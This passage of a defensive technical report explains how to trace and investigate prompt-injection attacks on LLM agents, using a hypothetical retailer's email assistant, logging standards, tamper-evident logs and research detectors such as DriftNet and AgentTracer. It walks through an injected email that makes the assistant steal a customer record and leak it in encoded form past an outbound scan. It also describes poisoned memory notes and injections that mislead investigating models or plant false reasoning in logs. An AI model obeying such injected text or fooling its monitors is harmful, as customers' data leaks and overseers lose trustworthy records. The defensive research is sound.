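OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version from before the move, leaves prompts, replies, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents out of the trace unless the operator turns on recording, because they are often large and sensitive. The default trace contains model and tool names, token counts and times, but none of the injection's text. Even with recording on, some software can shorten long messages, which could cut off an injection at the end of an email.

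### What an injection inquiry needs

| Field | Use in an inquiry | In the OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Makes actions outside the task stand out | Opt-in |
| Model version and version of the standing instructions | Identifies the vulnerable software and lets staff repeat the request | Model name by default, text of the instructions opt-in |
| Each retrieved item, with its source and hash | Locates the attacker's text | Opt-in, with an identifier and a relevance score but no required hash |
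| Tool arguments and results | Establish what the model did and which data it obtained | Opt-in |
| Identity and permissions used | Establish whose authority the agent acted on | Name and version of the agent only |
| Filter and scanner scores | Separate attacks that the detectors missed from flags that staff ignored | A general event for evaluation scores could hold them |
| Egress destinations | Establish where data went and which other requests contacted the same server | Opt-in, as part of the tool arguments |

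The hash matters most for web pages. An attacker can remove an injection from a page after using it, so the page that staff visit a week later may be harmless. With a hash recorded at the time, staff can check whether a copy matches what the model read. They cannot recover the text from the hash, so the retailer has to store the text as well. Storing each item once and referring to it by its hash saves space, because the same email appears in the context of every later model call.

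The application should label each item with its source when the text arrives, because an agent under an attacker's control could give the wrong source. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed recording system for groups of agents, leaves this labelling to recorders that the agents cannot influence.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the conventions identify which agent software ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits, which an auditor also wants to know. The retailer can add the service account that made each lookup, the records that account could read, and the ticket it was working on.

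The table omits the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) excludes it from its logs because its form varies between models and because providers may forbid customers to store it. Sardianos and colleagues would keep an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, but not treat it as evidence of what caused an action.

### The attack in seven steps

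Suppose the retailer records all of these fields, and a customer-service employee asks the assistant to answer the email from the earlier example. This time the injection also tells the model to encode the stolen record, so the outbound scan finds nothing. All seven spans share a trace ID, and step 1 is the parent of steps 2 to 7. The right-hand column assumes a simpler log that keeps only the employee's prompt and the final reply.

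| Step | Full trace | Log of prompt and final reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Ticket 5107; "Draft a reply to the latest email"; the assistant's service account | The employee's prompt |
| 2. Email read | Sender, full text with the injection, hash, input-filter score below the threshold | Nothing |
| 3. Model call | Model and instruction versions, assembled context, output requesting customer 20417's record | Nothing |
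| 4. Record lookup | Customer number 20417; name, address and phone number returned; permission to read all records | Nothing |
| 5. Model call | Context with the record added; output containing a draft reply and a request to fetch an address with a long encoded string | Nothing beyond the draft, which is also in step 7 |
| 6. Web fetch | Full address, server contacted, response received, outbound scan without a match | Nothing |
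| 7. Reply | Text, recipient, outbound scan without a match | The text |

The simpler log contains an ordinary task and an ordinary answer. Staff reading it could not tell that an attack had happened, let alone which email caused it, whose data the attacker took or where the data went. If the log kept the whole context of the last model call as the "prompt", it would include the email and the stolen record but not the fetch, which the model requested in its output.

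Other systems may hold some of the missing facts. The email is still in the mailbox, and a firewall may have logged the attacker's server. But without a shared trace ID, staff have to match these records by time. The retailer handles 4,000 requests in its busiest hour, so a firewall entry from that hour that is accurate to the minute could match any of about 67 requests.

A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings falls between the two. It would show that the assistant looked up a record and then fetched a page while answering an email, but the conventions for tool calls would leave out which record and which page. Instrumenting the tool's web requests separately might capture the page's address.

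### Requests and steps missing from the record

Many tracing systems save money by recording only a sample of requests, and W3C gives one in 100 as an example. At that rate, each attack has a 1% chance of being recorded. If one injection a day succeeded against the retailer, it would record a successful attack about once every 100 days. An attacker would have to make 69 attempts before the retailer was more likely than not to have recorded at least one.

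Complete traces become even rarer if each program makes its own random choice about which requests to record. With three programs each recording 1% of requests, only one request in a million would have a complete trace. The flag in W3C's header avoids this by passing the first program's decision to the others. However, W3C treats the flag as a recommendation because a caller might abuse it, contain a bug, or send more traffic than the receiving service can record.

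A better method for security is to hold each trace until the request finishes, then decide whether to keep it. The retailer could keep every trace that contains a flag, a refused tool call or a fetch from an unfamiliar server, plus a small random sample of the rest. The fetch rule would keep the trace of the example attack, even though both scans missed it. The trace of an attack that triggers none of the rules would still have only a 1% chance of being kept.

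The retailer can probably keep a full trace of every request. If each trace takes up 100 kilobytes, 50,000 requests a day add up to 5 gigabytes a day, or 450 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on one ordinary disk. Sampling is harder to avoid for a consumer service with a thousand times the traffic.

A request's trace can miss steps even when every request is recorded. An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, for example by asking a refunds agent to check an order. If it does so through a shared file or chat message without a trace ID, the refunds agent's work appears as an unrelated request. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore record, for each delegated action, which agent asked for it, the entry in that agent's log, and the authority that agent passed on.

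*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes injections that enter an agent's long-term memory in one session without doing any immediate harm and influence a later session. The later session has a new trace ID, and its trace shows only that the agent read a note from its own memory. To connect the two sessions, the application has to store the original trace ID and source with each memory entry, and record which entries each session reads. It also has to keep that link for as long as the memory exists. If the retailer deletes traces after 30 days and a poisoned note takes effect on day 60, staff can find the note but not the email it came from.

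Some steps run on a vendor's servers. Many model providers offer built-in web search that sends requests from the provider's computers, so only the provider can observe them, as in the ShadowLeak attack. W3C's flag can indicate to an outside service that the caller is recording a request, but the retailer still depends on the provider to keep a record and share it. Before choosing a product, the retailer should find out which steps the provider logs, in how much detail and for how long.

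Finally, an application may perform actions that it never reports. Wang notes that agent spans appear only if the software framework produces them, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic recording doesn't cover. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries for each type of step, including memory writes and messages between agents, so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap. This works only for steps that pass through a recorder. If an image tool downloaded every link in an email without going through one, there would be no gap because the downloads were never numbered.

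### Recording from the operating system

Every file access and network connection goes through the operating system, including those the application doesn't log. AgentSight, a research tool from 2025, records an agent's activity at this level without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel.

AgentSight collects two streams of events. It hooks into the encryption library to read the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted and the model's replies after they are decrypted. It also records system events, such as which programs start and which files they open. It then links the two streams using the timing of events, which program started which, and matching arguments. If the model asks for a harmless-looking script and the script starts a second program that contacts an unknown server, the trace includes the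 connection to that server even though the application reported only the script. AgentSight's developers report a slowdown below 3%.

The retailer could check its traces against such a record. Any outgoing connection without a matching span is a step that the application did not trace, whether or not an attacker caused it.

System-level recording covers only computers that the retailer controls, so it misses steps on a vendor's servers. Sardianos and colleagues also point out that an agent's text can influence its actions without leaving any link between the two at the operating-system level. For example, the system can record that a program received an email and later opened a connection, but not that the email's wording prompted the connection. AgentSight's copy of the model traffic can supply that wording, but this makes its log as sensitive as the application's own traces.

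### A second copy of the customers' data

A full trace copies customer data into another database, including data that the outbound scan is meant to keep from leaving the system. In the example, customer 20417's details appear in the lookup result, in the context of the next model call and, encoded, in the fetched address. Anyone who breaks into the trace store can read thousands of such records without using prompt injection.

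The retailer can protect the traces in several ways, and each costs an investigator something different:

| Measure | Protection | What an inquiry loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Permanently replaces recognised personal data with tags such as {NAME} | Whose record the attacker took, unless a customer number remains |
| Tokenisation | Replaces each recognised value with a code and keeps the key to the codes elsewhere | Little while the key exists; afterwards, the real values |
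| Encryption with restricted access | Makes the content unreadable except to a few staff | Time, and the ability to search all content quickly |
| Short retention | Deletes the content after a fixed period | Everything about attacks discovered later |

Tokenisation preserves more information than redaction because it always replaces the same value with the same code. An investigator can tell that a phone number from the lookup reappears in a later reply without seeing the number itself. But both methods depend on PII recognisers, which miss many names and addresses. They would also miss the encoded string in step 6, so anyone who decoded it could read the record.

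Names tokenised before the model call can still end up in the trace. In an example from Langfuse, software replaces the names in a court transcript with codes before the model call and restores them in the answer. The trace records both the replacement and the restored answer, so it contains the real names. An operator who wants them out of the trace has to tokenise every span before storing it. Tokenising before the model call does ensure that a hijacked model can leak only the codes, as long as the software does not restore the real values in tool arguments.

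Encrypting the retailer's traces and restricting access to them is the best approach, because it removes nothing that an investigator might need. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only references to it in the spans. Engineers could then use the spans for everyday troubleshooting and open the text only for a security investigation. The retailer could keep the spans for a year and delete the text after 90 days, except for requests under investigation.

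No retention period suits every attack. Under a 90-day limit, the trace of a theft discovered in the fourth month is already gone, but keeping the text for a year would expose roughly four times as many customer records if someone broke into the trace store.

### Legal duties to keep and to delete

Under the storage-limitation principle in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an operator may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The related principle of data minimisation restricts what the operator collects. Neither principle sets a number of days, so the retailer has to decide how long it needs traces to investigate attacks and be able to justify that period.

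By contrast, the EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' providers and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not require the full text of every conversation to be logged, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

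These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An assistant that only answers a shop's emails would normally fall into neither group, so the GDPR matters more for the retailer.

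### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the trace. An agent that can run commands on its own machine might gain access to the logs, and so might a dishonest employee, though most attackers who send an injection by email never do. The first safeguard is to send the records to a system that the agent cannot write to or delete from.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

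hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of entry i. If an intruder edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The intruder could recalculate every hash from 500 onwards to make the log look consistent, so the operator has to keep a recent hash somewhere the intruder cannot change it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder of this kind. Each entry covers the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources in the context, the code versions, and any delegation from another agent. The recorder chains the entries, combines the hashes of every 100 into a single hash, and publishes that hash, but none of the log's content, on a public blockchain.

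They tested the recorder by altering a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against, but the combined hashes revealed those too. Only the published hashes exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log. Recording took about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for a plain log, and the difference is negligible next to the time a model call takes.

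Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing to a low-cost blockchain network would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. At seven entries per request, the retailer would pay about $8 a day. It probably has no reason to publish, since the researchers consider a hash chain and storage that cannot be overwritten sufficient for internal audits. The blockchain is for disputes between organisations that trust neither each other nor a common third party.

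A hash chain cannot prove that the log is complete. If the application never reports a fetch, the chain protects a record that omits it. The chain also doesn't guarantee that entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are true.

Deletion is also awkward because removing an entry breaks the chain. The recorder therefore chains only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, and stores the encrypted content separately. Destroying the key then makes the content unreadable without breaking the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting one entry's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. Their batch keys are derived from one master secret, so anyone with that secret can recalculate a deleted batch key too. If each ticket had an independent random key, the retailer could erase one customer's text without affecting anyone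 else's. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

They also tested whether the eight fields make an investigation easier. They planted a prompt injection in an artificial log and asked five questions, including which document contained the injection and which actions followed from it. A text search of a plain log for the relevant policy check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct (1.3% precision). A search for the delegated action returned 13 entries, also with one correct (7.7%). Looking up the named fields gave 100% precision and recall on all five questions.

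The hash chain does not explain this improvement, because a version of the recorder with the fields but no chain did just as well. The comparison was also uneven, because the field lookup searched for one policy rule by name, while the text search used general terms such as "guardrail" that appear all over the log. Searching the plain log for the name of the rule might have worked nearly as well. The scenarios were synthetic, Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, and they ran the test only once. The test supports storing sources, policy checks and delegations in separate fields, but it does not measure how much time a real investigator would save.

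## Finding the injection in a trace

To investigate the example attack, the retailer's staff first have to pick its trace out of 50,000 a day and then work out which of its steps to distrust. The first task, judging a run, means deciding from its trace whether an injection hijacked it. Software that does this must raise few false alarms across all runs. The second task, tracing an action, means starting from something staff already know is bad, such as a fetch from the attacker's server, and working back to the text that caused it. Software for this task handles only a few cases, but it has to identify the right email.

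For the seven steps of the example trace, the correct answers are:

| Step | Judging the run | Tracing the fetch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee's request | Benign | Establishes what the employee authorised |
| 2. Email read | Injection point | Injection point, with the email as the source |
| 3. Model call requesting customer 20417's record | Hijacked | Decision behind the lookup |
| 4. Record lookup | Hijacked | First tool call in the attack |
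| 5. Model call with the draft and the fetch request | Hijacked, though the draft is harmless | Decision behind the fetch |
| 6. Web fetch | Hijacked | Known bad action, where the search begins |
| 7. Reply | Benign | Not part of the attack |

If the assistant had read the email and ignored its instructions, step 2 would be a resisted injection and all the other steps would be benign.

### Learning what normal runs look like

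One way to judge runs is to learn what normal ones look like and flag the rest, which requires no examples of attacks. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a system that needs only the input, output and order of each tool call. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these, so the system never sees the agent's prompts or reasoning. It works as follows:

1. It sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which normal runs use them. Tools that can come in either order share a level.
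2. It splits each run into short sequences that pass down through the levels. If a clinic's agent analyses a patient's symptoms and then recommends both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the run yields two sequences, one for each department.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics.
4. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

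Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The clinic scores imply that the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones. At that rate, the retailer would receive about 1,700 false flags a day.

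In a red-team exercise at a technology company, the system also flagged 132 of 140 attempts to disrupt the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it finished checking the code. The 94.3% success rate is recall, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary runs the system would flag.

Unusual user requests or faulty tool results caused some of the abnormal runs in the clinic and purchasing tests, so an abnormal run is not necessarily a hijacked one. A hijacked run can also look normal. The retailer's assistant often looks up records and fetches links, so the order of calls in the example attack may match that of normal runs. TraceAegis would then catch the attack only if it had learned that the record should belong to the email's sender. It also never discards a learned relation between tools, so an unnoticed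 attack in the training logs could make the same sequence look normal from then on.

### Labelling every step

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) instead trained a small model, DriftNet, on labelled attacks. It classifies every step as benign, injection point, hijacked or resisted, and separately estimates the probability that an injection compromised the run.

DriftNet's input for each step is the tool's name, the agent's written reasoning, the call's arguments and the result. An existing text encoder converts this into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe any email and web addresses in the arguments, mainly whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A transformer with fewer than two million trained parameters then processes all the steps together, so a suspicious fetch can affect the label of an email the agent read earlier. The inputs do not include the user's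 request, so the steps are DriftNet's only information about the task.

The training and test data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which presents 12,536 artificial runs by email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. The agent follows an injection in 5,536 of them and resists one in 1,500. Another 4,000 are ordinary harmless runs. The last 1,500 are hard harmless cases, which contain something that resembles an attack, such as a genuine security warning.

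For the test, Pinjari and Saint-Germain set aside 1,722 runs whose task templates did not occur in the training data. DriftNet's F1 was 0.983, and it found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. They compared it with a simple classifier that counts features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients:

| Kind of run | Runs in the test | Flagged by DriftNet | Flagged by the simple classifier |
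|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the injection serves the attacker | 450 | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| Agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 208 | 98.6% | 11.1% |
| Agent obeys only after further harmless steps | 117 | 93.2% | 17.1% |
| Agent resists the injection | 218 | 0% | 17.0% |
| Hard harmless case | 204 | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 525 | 1.5% | 9.0% |

The second row is closest to the retailer's example, in which the assistant steals one record and then finishes its reply. But every attacked run in AgentDrift begins with at least one harmless tool call, while the retailer's assistant reads the hostile email first, so DriftNet was not trained on any attack that starts this way.

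A different threshold would have corrected few of DriftNet's 26 mistakes in the test. It assigned a probability below 0.12 to 11 of the 12 attacks it missed, and above 0.99 to 12 of its 14 false alarms. Most of the missed attacks used only internal actions, such as freezing a bank card, so there was no outside address to reveal them. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so those misses may be due to faults in the data.

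### How far the DriftNet result carries over

A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated all the AgentDrift runs, both harmless and attacked, so DriftNet may have learned patterns specific to that model as well as the signs of an attack. DriftNet's perfect record on resisted injections could be partly due to how uniformly Llama-3.3-70B writes refusals.

The collection also has a flaw that often lets a detector identify attacked runs without looking at what the agent does. Each run takes place in a fictional world with a named user, company and contacts, and runs from the same world tend to belong to the same category. A lookup that uses only the world separates attacked runs from the rest with 86% accuracy. On the split used to test DriftNet, the lookup's accuracy is 87%, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. The names appear in the text that DriftNet reads, so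 part of its F1 may come from recognising them. Recognising the names does not explain how DriftNet finds the injection point, because they do not reveal which step contains the attacker's text.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain make no claim about real traffic, runs longer than 11 steps, or attackers who know about the detector. Web agents had the most false alarms, in 3.9% of runs without a successful attack, because ordinary browsing leads to outside addresses. An assistant that opens customers' links would have the same problem.

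Suppose a tenth of the retailer's 50,000 daily requests resembled the hard harmless cases. At its 2.9% error rate on those cases, DriftNet would wrongly flag about 145 of them a day. That rate comes from only six errors in 204 runs, so the true daily count could plausibly be from about 50 to 300. At the error rate for ordinary harmless runs, the other 45,000 requests would add nearly 700 false flags. Because successful attacks are rare, almost every flag would be false.

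DriftNet would be more useful as a second check on traces that another rule has already selected. In the earlier example, about 500 requests a day fetch something from an unlisted site, including the attack. With a false positive rate of 2.9%, DriftNet would wrongly flag about 15 of those. The retailer would first have to train DriftNet on its own assistant's runs, and could use its existing test injections as labelled attacks.

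### General-purpose models as judges

Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which was to show each trace to a general-purpose language model and ask whether an attack took place. They used the same five models as in TraceAegis. On their own, the models had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.87 for the clinic and between 0.51 and 0.85 for purchasing. Most of their errors were missed abnormal runs. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, wrongly flagged about 6 of 300 normal clinic runs but missed 67 of 300 abnormal ones.

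All five models are now more than a year old. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a newer benchmark, ATBench, on which even frontier models reached an F1 of only 0.767 when judging whether a run was safe. They also used a language model to check the labels in AgentDrift, and it misjudged the hard harmless cases.

These results suggest that asking a model for a verdict on each trace is not a reliable way to find hijacked runs. They don't establish that DriftNet is the better judge, because it was trained on 9,081 runs from the same generator as its test runs, whereas the general-purpose models were judging other data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain leave a direct comparison with a language-model judge to future work.

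### Three ways to work back from a bad action

Once staff learn of the fetch from a firewall entry or a customer's complaint, they no longer have to judge every run and only need to find out why the assistant made that one call. Researchers have tried three main approaches to this.

A dependency graph connects two steps when one uses the other's output. If the injection mentions customer number 20417, that number connects the email to the lookup. The connection between the lookup and the fetch is harder to find, because the fetched address contains the customer's record only in encoded form. Some calls share no data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells a coding agent to register the attacker's access key and then clear its working memory. The command to clear the memory has no arguments, so a graph of shared data cannot connect it to the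 rest of the attack.

Attribution methods score each piece of the model's context by how much it contributed to the bad action. In the example, a high score for a sentence in the email would point to the source. Yao and colleagues object that the scores may connect the source to the final action but do not recover the steps in between. Some methods, such as AttnLocate, calculate the scores from the attention weights the model gives to earlier text. The retailer cannot read these weights in a rented model.

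Staff can test whether the email caused the attack by replaying the run without it and checking whether the model still requests the fetch that sent the customer's data to the attacker. They have to use recorded tool results and disable the real tools, or the replay could send the data again. Removing the stolen record might also prevent the fetch, so a change in behaviour shows that the removed text was necessary to the attack, but not that it contained the injection.

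A model may also fail to repeat its mistake in a replay even when nothing has changed. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had one case suitable for a removal test. They replayed it twice unchanged and twice with material removed, but the bad action did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could not learn anything about the cause from the test. If an injection works on one replay in five, two unchanged replays will both fail 64% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once requires 14 unchanged replays, and a useful comparison requires a similar number with the email removed.

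When an agent has read dozens of pages, staff can narrow the search by ranking them by how likely each is to contain an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of eight open models to estimate, at each turn, whether the latest tool result contains an injection. In runs with unfamiliar tasks, attacks and standing instructions, the classifiers ranked a random turn with an injection above a random turn without one 93% to 98% of the time. These figures are slightly inflated because they used the test results to pick the best layer of each model.

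The retailer could use this method without access to its own model's internals. Dong and colleagues ran traces from other models through a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internals did about as well as classifiers trained on the original models' internals. The classifier detects exposure to an injection whether or not the agent followed it. Staff could use it to help find the email once they know about the fetch, but not to determine whether the assistant had been hijacked.

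### AgentTracer

AgentTracer builds its graph from the agent's reasons for each call, so it can connect calls that share no data. It takes a known bad action and the agent's logs, and then works in four stages:

1. It finds the bad action in the logs and keeps the part between it and the user request just before it. If several calls match, it starts with the most recent.
2. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning and notes what prompted each successful tool call. The result is a graph whose points are the user's request and the items the agent obtained, such as emails and records. Each tool call is an arrow from whatever prompted it to whatever it produced.
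3. It compares each call with what the user authorised. The user's request rarely lists every step, so AgentTracer adds rules for 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. A request to send a report, for instance, also permits finding and reading it. A call fails the comparison if the action, its target or a condition on it conflicts with this authorisation.
4. Starting from the bad action, it follows unauthorised calls backwards until there are no more. If the trail ends at outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source. If it ends anywhere else, AgentTracer does not blame an injection, because the agent may simply have made a mistake.

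In the retailer's case, the employee asked for a reply to the latest email. That request permits reading the email and looking up its sender, but not looking up customer 20417 or contacting an unknown server. An investigator can trace the fetch back to the stolen record, and the lookup of that record back to the email. The search stops there because the employee authorised reading the email.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed the attack logs with five months of ordinary activity by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, including 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94.17% of attacks. Of the calls it reported, 93.56% belonged to the attack, and it recovered 90.25% of the attackers' calls.

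The test was easier than its 9,000 background calls suggest, because AgentTracer starts from the bad action and can discard most of those calls in the first stage. When Yao and colleagues replaced this narrowing with a language model's analysis of the whole history, accuracy on a separate set of 100 attacks fell only from 91% to 89%, though the analysis took 31% longer. Comparing calls with the user's authorisation mattered much more, since accuracy dropped to 64% when a language model judged each call without the structured rules.

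Yao and colleagues compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on another 100 attacks. Two were general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, which investigated the logs. Agent-BOM (the graph that Li and colleagues propose for auditing agents), AgentArmor and AuthGraph follow dependencies, and AuthGraph also models authorisation. Yao and colleagues class the other two, NeuroTaint and ARGUS, as methods that remove or replace parts of the context.

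| Method | Correct injection point | Attack calls recovered | Reported calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

AgentArmor recovered more of each attack than AgentTracer did, but almost half the calls it reported were unrelated to the attack. The ranking is provisional because Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival methods from their published descriptions. They also left out attribution methods.

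AgentTracer depends on the agent's written reasoning, which the retailer may not have been allowed to store. When Yao and colleagues connected calls by time instead of by reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer also needs someone to supply the suspicious action, and it does not cover attacks that produce no tool call, such as a biased summary.

An injection that entered the agent's memory in an earlier session is also outside the part of the log that the tracing method normally searches. In an exploratory test on 45 such cases, an extended version of the method found the injection point more than 85% of the time, but Yao and colleagues consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

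All the full tests used real attacks, so they do not show how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace a software fault to an innocent email. Yao and colleagues did check the authorisation stage on 100 harmless runs. That stage wrongly rejected 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). It also rejected 25 steps in which the agent had departed from the user's request without any injection. A customer-service assistant may be harder to assess than the benchmark agents, because customers' emails are supposed to influence what it does and sometimes give it a good reason to open another person's record.

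### Letting a language model read the evidence

Codex and OpenClaw named the wrong injection point, or none, in about 3 of 10 attacks. Both presumably ran on deepseek-v4-flash, which Yao and colleagues used for every method that needed a model, and a stronger model might do better. Even a correct answer can be a guess, and readers may not be able to tell this from a fluent report.

Yun and colleagues tested this with 64 recorded actions from AgentDojo's simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent was supposed to list the inputs it had relied on, using labels such as "in-3". Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to identify which earlier records contained a particular value, such as the account number for a payment, and which of those the agent had cited.

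To answer the last question, an investigator needs a table that links each label to a record. Yun and colleagues first withheld this table. In 28 cases, the only justified answer was then that the evidence was insufficient:

| Response in the 28 cases, without the table | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Said the evidence was insufficient | 2 | 7 |
| Gave an unsupported answer that was right | 22 | 12 |
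| Gave an unsupported answer that was wrong | 4 | 9 |

Sonnet had no trouble reading the log, since it found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, but it guessed the missing connection. Checking with a second model would not have solved the problem, because in 11 cases both models made the same correct but unsupported guess. An investigator who accepted such guesses could not tell the correct ones from the wrong ones.

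With the table, Sonnet gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Across all 64 cases, each model still got 15 wrong. A program that matched values and looked up labels made no mistakes, with or without the table. The retailer should therefore keep the table with each trace and use a program for this kind of matching. Even a verified citation shows only which record the agent claimed to use, which may not be the text that influenced the agent.

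The experiment covered only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with one answer per model for each version of the evidence. Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so the results do not show how often real logs lack one.

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model for the diagnosis. Its software translates logs from five agent systems into a common format and matches each call with its result. It then follows recorded links backwards from one consequential action, such as writing a file or sending data, and applies a policy fixed before the run. Every claim in its report must cite a recorded event. If required evidence is missing, the software marks the trace as insufficient. Anyone with the same records and policy can reproduce the report without rerunning the agent.

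AgentTriage produced a fully correct diagnosis with the required evidence in 85.8% of 120 cases. A language-model judge given the same records and required to use the same report format did so in 68.3%. Of the claims AgentTriage made, 3.6% lacked proper support.

AgentTriage would be better at showing the retailer what happened than why. It does not infer influence from matching text, so it could not verify that the customer number came from the email unless the assistant's software had recorded this. It also examines the latest completed consequential action in a run. If the assistant sent its reply after the fetch, AgentTriage would examine the harmless reply and miss the theft, so staff would have to end the trace at the fetch before analysing it.

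A language model that investigates an attack has to read the attacker's text, which may be written to manipulate the investigator as well as the assistant. The attacker could claim in the email that the security team had approved the fetch, or tell any model reviewing the log to blame a different message. The EchoLeak injection already included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email it came from. Yun and colleagues planned attacks that would shift the blame to a harmless input, but none of the 214 completed runs delivered the attacker's text, so the experiment didn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

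AgentTracer has a related weakness because it assumes attackers cannot alter the logs, even though a hijacked agent writes the reasoning recorded in them. An injection could tell the assistant to describe the fetch as a routine parcel check, and AgentTracer's language model would read that explanation.

The retailer can limit the damage by giving an investigating model no tools that send or change data. A successful injection could then produce a false report but not another leak. Staff should open the record that the report cites, as plain text, and check that it explains the bad action. In the example, they could also run a text search of the trace for the attacker's domain. If the injection spelled out the address, the search would find it in the email even if the model's report was false.

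## From alert to containment and repair

Once staff have traced the fetch to the attacker's email, they can explain one request, but they don't yet know whether the same email has hijacked other requests or will hijack the next one.

In the seven-step attack on ticket 5107, neither the input filter nor the outbound scan caught the theft of customer 20417's record. Suppose a second check on fetches from unlisted sites flags the request an hour later, and a staff member opens the trace.

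### The response in order

| Step | What it depends on | If that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the attack | Customer on the ticket, customer looked up, full fetched address | Staff cannot tell the theft from a parcel-tracking link |
| Stop the session or tool | Ticket number, and a separate switch for each tool | Staff have to shut down the whole assistant |
| Revoke exposed credentials | The assembled context, which contains every key the model could read | Staff have to replace every key the assistant might have reached |
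| Remove the email and any memory of it | Source and hash of each item, trace ID stored with each memory entry | The email may hijack another request, or staff have to erase all recent memory |
| Search for related attacks | Sender, text and destination in every trace | Earlier victims remain unknown |
| Establish whose data left | Lookup results and fetched address | Staff have to treat every record the assistant could read as exposed |
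| Notify | Customer number, types of data, time of the leak | The retailer can only warn everybody or nobody |
| Add the case to the tests | Full email, tool results, versions of the model and instructions | Staff can only test an approximation |

With a full trace, the retailer can confirm the alert in minutes by checking that the looked-up record belongs to someone other than the customer on the ticket and that the string in the fetched address decodes to that record. It can pause the fetch tool even before confirming this. Microsoft says that in its own incident response, it puts containment first and investigates in parallel. Its *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before they know the cause.

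In this case the assistant finished within seconds, so there is no session left to stop. The email is still dangerous because the assistant will read it again whenever someone works on ticket 5107. Staff should move it somewhere the assistant cannot reach and keep a copy as evidence. If the assistant saved a note from the email to its memory, staff also need to check the sessions that read the note, because they may have saved further notes based on it.

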